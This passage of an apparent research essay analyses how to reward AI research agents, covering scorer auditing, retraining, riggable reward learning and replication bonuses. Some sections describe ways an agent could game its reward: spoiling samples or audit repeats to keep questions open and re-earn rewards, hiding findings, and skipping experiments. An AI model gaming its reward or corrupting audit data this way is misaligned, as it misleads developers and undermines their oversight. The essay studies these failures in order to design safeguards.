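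Repeating a measurement can't expose a fault that affects every run in the same way. Suppose the instrument actually detects acidity, with 90% accuracy, and acidity has nothing to do with whether a compound kills this bacterium. Two runs on the same compound still agree 82% of the time, the scorer's confidence rises, and entropy falls as predicted. To find this fault, developers need ground truth, such as compounds whose effects they already know, a different method of measurement, or the results of later trials. Known compounds also take fewer runs, as the table shows, but they only test the instrument on familiar cases. Later trials would test it on new ones, but perhaps years after the agent received its reward.

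### Retraining the scorer

Once an audit finds an error, the developers need data to correct it. Published findings are plentiful but biased toward positive results. Suppose 10% of the hypotheses in a field are true, tests detect 80% of these, and 5% of tests on false hypotheses come out positive. If journals publish all 125 positives from 1,000 tests but only a fifth of the 875 negatives, 42% of published results are positive. A scorer that used 42% as its prior probability that a hypothesis is true would give a perfect test 0.98 bits, when the correct score, based on the 10% rate, is 0.47.

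Registered reports are less affected by this filter, and the developers' log avoids it if it includes every run. But the log covers only the experiments that the agent chose, and *Learning to Outgrow a Theory* (2026) proves that this can hide an error forever. For example, suppose the scorer's theory has one unknown, which affects how bacteria respond to a drug's dose, and wrongly assumes that temperature makes no difference. Every dose experiment has some EIG because it measures the unknown more precisely. Temperature experiments have none, so an agent that always picks the highest EIG never runs one. The dose results match the theory perfectly, so auditing the log doesn't reveal the error.

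The paper's remedy is to propose changes to the theory and value each experiment by how clearly it would distinguish a proposed change from everything the current theory allows. Developers could also choose a small share of experiments at random, which doesn't require anyone to guess what the theory is missing.

The nearest evidence on repeated retraining comes from reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). A reward model learns to predict which of two responses people prefer, and developers then use it to train a language model. The language model may learn to score highly without giving better responses, a problem called overoptimisation. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, retrained the reward model over four rounds, each time with comparisons of the language model's latest responses. Overoptimisation tended to decrease, but the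 improvements shrank after three rounds and some overoptimisation remained after four.

Training the reward model on data from all rounds worked best, which suggests developers should retrain a scorer on the whole log. Restarting the language model from its original version each round was also reliable, though it limited how far training could go. Models that continued from later versions often failed to recover from early overoptimisation.

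The experiment used small models, and a larger model stood in for the people. The language model couldn't change the larger model's judgements, but a research agent may be able to influence the results used to retrain its scorer. Evaluators who adapt can make this problem worse. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (2026) models AI research and peer review as a game in which the evaluators' choices reinforce the authors' behaviour under some conditions.

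### Keeping a question open

Carrying the posterior forward limits the reward for one question only if the results are genuine. It also gives the agent a reason to keep the question unsettled. An agent could spoil its samples and earn the same extra reward as with the broken instrument, without falsifying any readings.

The agent can gain more from tampering with results if the scorer is retrained. Suppose the agent has tested 20 compounds twice each, for an expected total of 14.8 bits. If it then spoils the repeats that the developers use for their audit, the test will appear to produce only noise. The retrained scorer will discard the earlier results and return all 20 compounds to even odds, so the agent can earn the reward again with a different test.

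Training would encourage this only if the agent gets credit for later rewards. With a one-step reward, the agent gains nothing by spoiling a sample. A multi-step reward can teach the agent to calibrate its instrument first, but can also teach it to leave questions unresolved.

*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) studies this problem in general. In its example, a child asks one parent which career to pursue and is then rewarded according to the answer. Success as a banker is worth 10, and success as a doctor is worth 1. If the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor", the child can choose the reward by choosing whom to ask. The paper calls a learning process that allows this "riggable".

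One remedy, also described in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019), is to make the expected result of the learning process the same whatever the agent does. Armstrong and colleagues show that this isn't enough. Suppose a coin toss decides whether an agent plays white or black at chess, and the agent is rewarded if its side wins. Before the toss, the agent can reverse the rule so that it is rewarded for losing. The chance that the reward favours white is still one half, but losing is much easier than winning. They therefore recommend the stronger condition that the reward function depend only on facts about the environment that the agent can't control.

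Developers could approximate this by having a separate system run the audit repeats on samples the agent never handles, and correcting the scorer's outcome model using only those repeats. The scorer could still use the agent's own results to update its probabilities for individual hypotheses, although the agent could still spoil the samples it handles.

An agent can also keep a question open by hiding what it knows. In Li's model, a firm pays a scientist to develop a drug, and the scientist may privately see a sign that the project is promising. If the firm knew, it would prefer to pay a smaller bonus for success, because a confident scientist needs less encouragement, so the scientist has a reason to hide the sign. Li proves that an optimal contract pays a bonus for verifiable success, with the amount depending on the date and not on the findings the scientist reports. Making the findings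 verifiable doesn't help, because a scientist who can't fake a finding can still hide one. This is another reason to log everything a research agent runs, since checking its claims would not reveal what it left out.

### Checking how well the agent runs the experiment

An agent that gets its full reward for choosing an experiment has no reason to run it well, or at all. Journals have a related problem. *Publication Design with Incentives in Mind* (2025) argues that a publication rule must make research worthwhile for the researcher and limit manipulation once the results are known.

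Rewarding results encourages effort but discourages risky projects. *Rationalizing risk aversion in science* (Gross and Bergstrom, 2023) models a scientific community that sees its members' discoveries but not their effort or the risks they took. When a project fails, the community cannot tell whether it was risky or the scientist was lazy, so rewards that encourage effort also penalize bad luck. Result-blind rewards remove that penalty, but they also remove the incentive to work hard.

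In this model, developers have an advantage over the community because they can record every command the agent runs. They can check this record and cancel the reward if the agent departed from the plan, skipped the controls or never ran the experiment. Suppose a penalty for long runs reduces the agent's reward by 0.05 bits when it works carefully. If the developers check one experiment in five and detect all careless work in those they check, a careless agent loses an average of 0.106 bits on a test worth 0.531 bits, which is more than the 0.05 bits it gains by avoiding the penalty.

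The checker should see the plan, the commands and the control readings, but not whether the result supported the hypothesis. Otherwise, it might examine disappointing results more strictly, and the agent's reward would again depend on the result.

### Three ways to pay the agent

The simplest arrangement uses a fixed scorer and a reward that doesn't depend on an experiment's results. Developers can retrain the scorer periodically or add a delayed bonus for findings that replicate.

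If the bonus applies only to positive findings, a large one can make the agent prefer a less informative experiment. Suppose the agent chooses between perfect tests of a known antibiotic, which has a 99% chance of working, and a new compound, which has a 50% chance. With a bonus of B bits, the expected reward is 0.081 + 0.99B for testing the antibiotic and 1 + 0.5B for testing the new compound. Once B exceeds about 1.9, the agent does better by testing the antibiotic, as it would if rewarded for positive results alone.

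Giving a bonus B for any result that replicates, positive or negative, avoids this problem. With the 0.9/0.1 test, a careful run matches a careful repeat 82% of the time and a spoiled run matches it 50% of the time, so careful work raises the expected bonus by 0.32B. If B is 0.2 bits, that increase is 0.064 bits, which is more than the 0.05 bits lost by taking care.

The developers should compare instrument readings instead of the agent's reports. If the agent doesn't look at its data and just reports that the known antibiotic works, it will match the repeat 89% of the time, so it would earn more by ignoring the experiment. The bonus also rewards faults that repeat, such as measuring acidity by mistake, unless the replication uses a different method.

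| | Fixed scorer | Retrained scorer | Added replication bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors in the scorer | Last throughout training | Shrink if the data are honest and varied | Depend on whether developers also retrain the scorer |
| Ways to profit from false results | Keeping questions open | Also misleading the retraining | Also earning the bonus, if the agent can influence the replication |
| Reason to run the experiment well | None without a separate check | None without a separate check | The bonus |
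| Extra cost | None | Audit experiments | Replications and a delay |

A fixed scorer is adequate for a short project in a field where developers have already tested it. In a longer project, the agent would keep choosing the wrong experiments because of the scorer's errors, so retraining the scorer is probably worth the risk if a separate system supplies the audit data. The bonus is most useful where developers can't check the agent's work directly. They can replicate one result in ten and multiply the bonus by ten, which gives the same average reward as replicating every result but makes learning slower.

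We found no test since 2025 that compares these arrangements on AI research agents. For result-blind rewards with a fixed scorer, the closest evidence is AR-BED, which learned to play Twenty Questions. Wolf and colleagues tested retraining, but on ordinary language-model responses. For replication, *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research* (2026) comes closest. It describes Faraday, an agent that replicated research better than frontier coding agents on tasks like those it trained on, and on most measures for unfamiliar tasks. Faraday was rewarded for reproducing other people's work rather than for producing findings that others could reproduce, but a similar system could run the replications.
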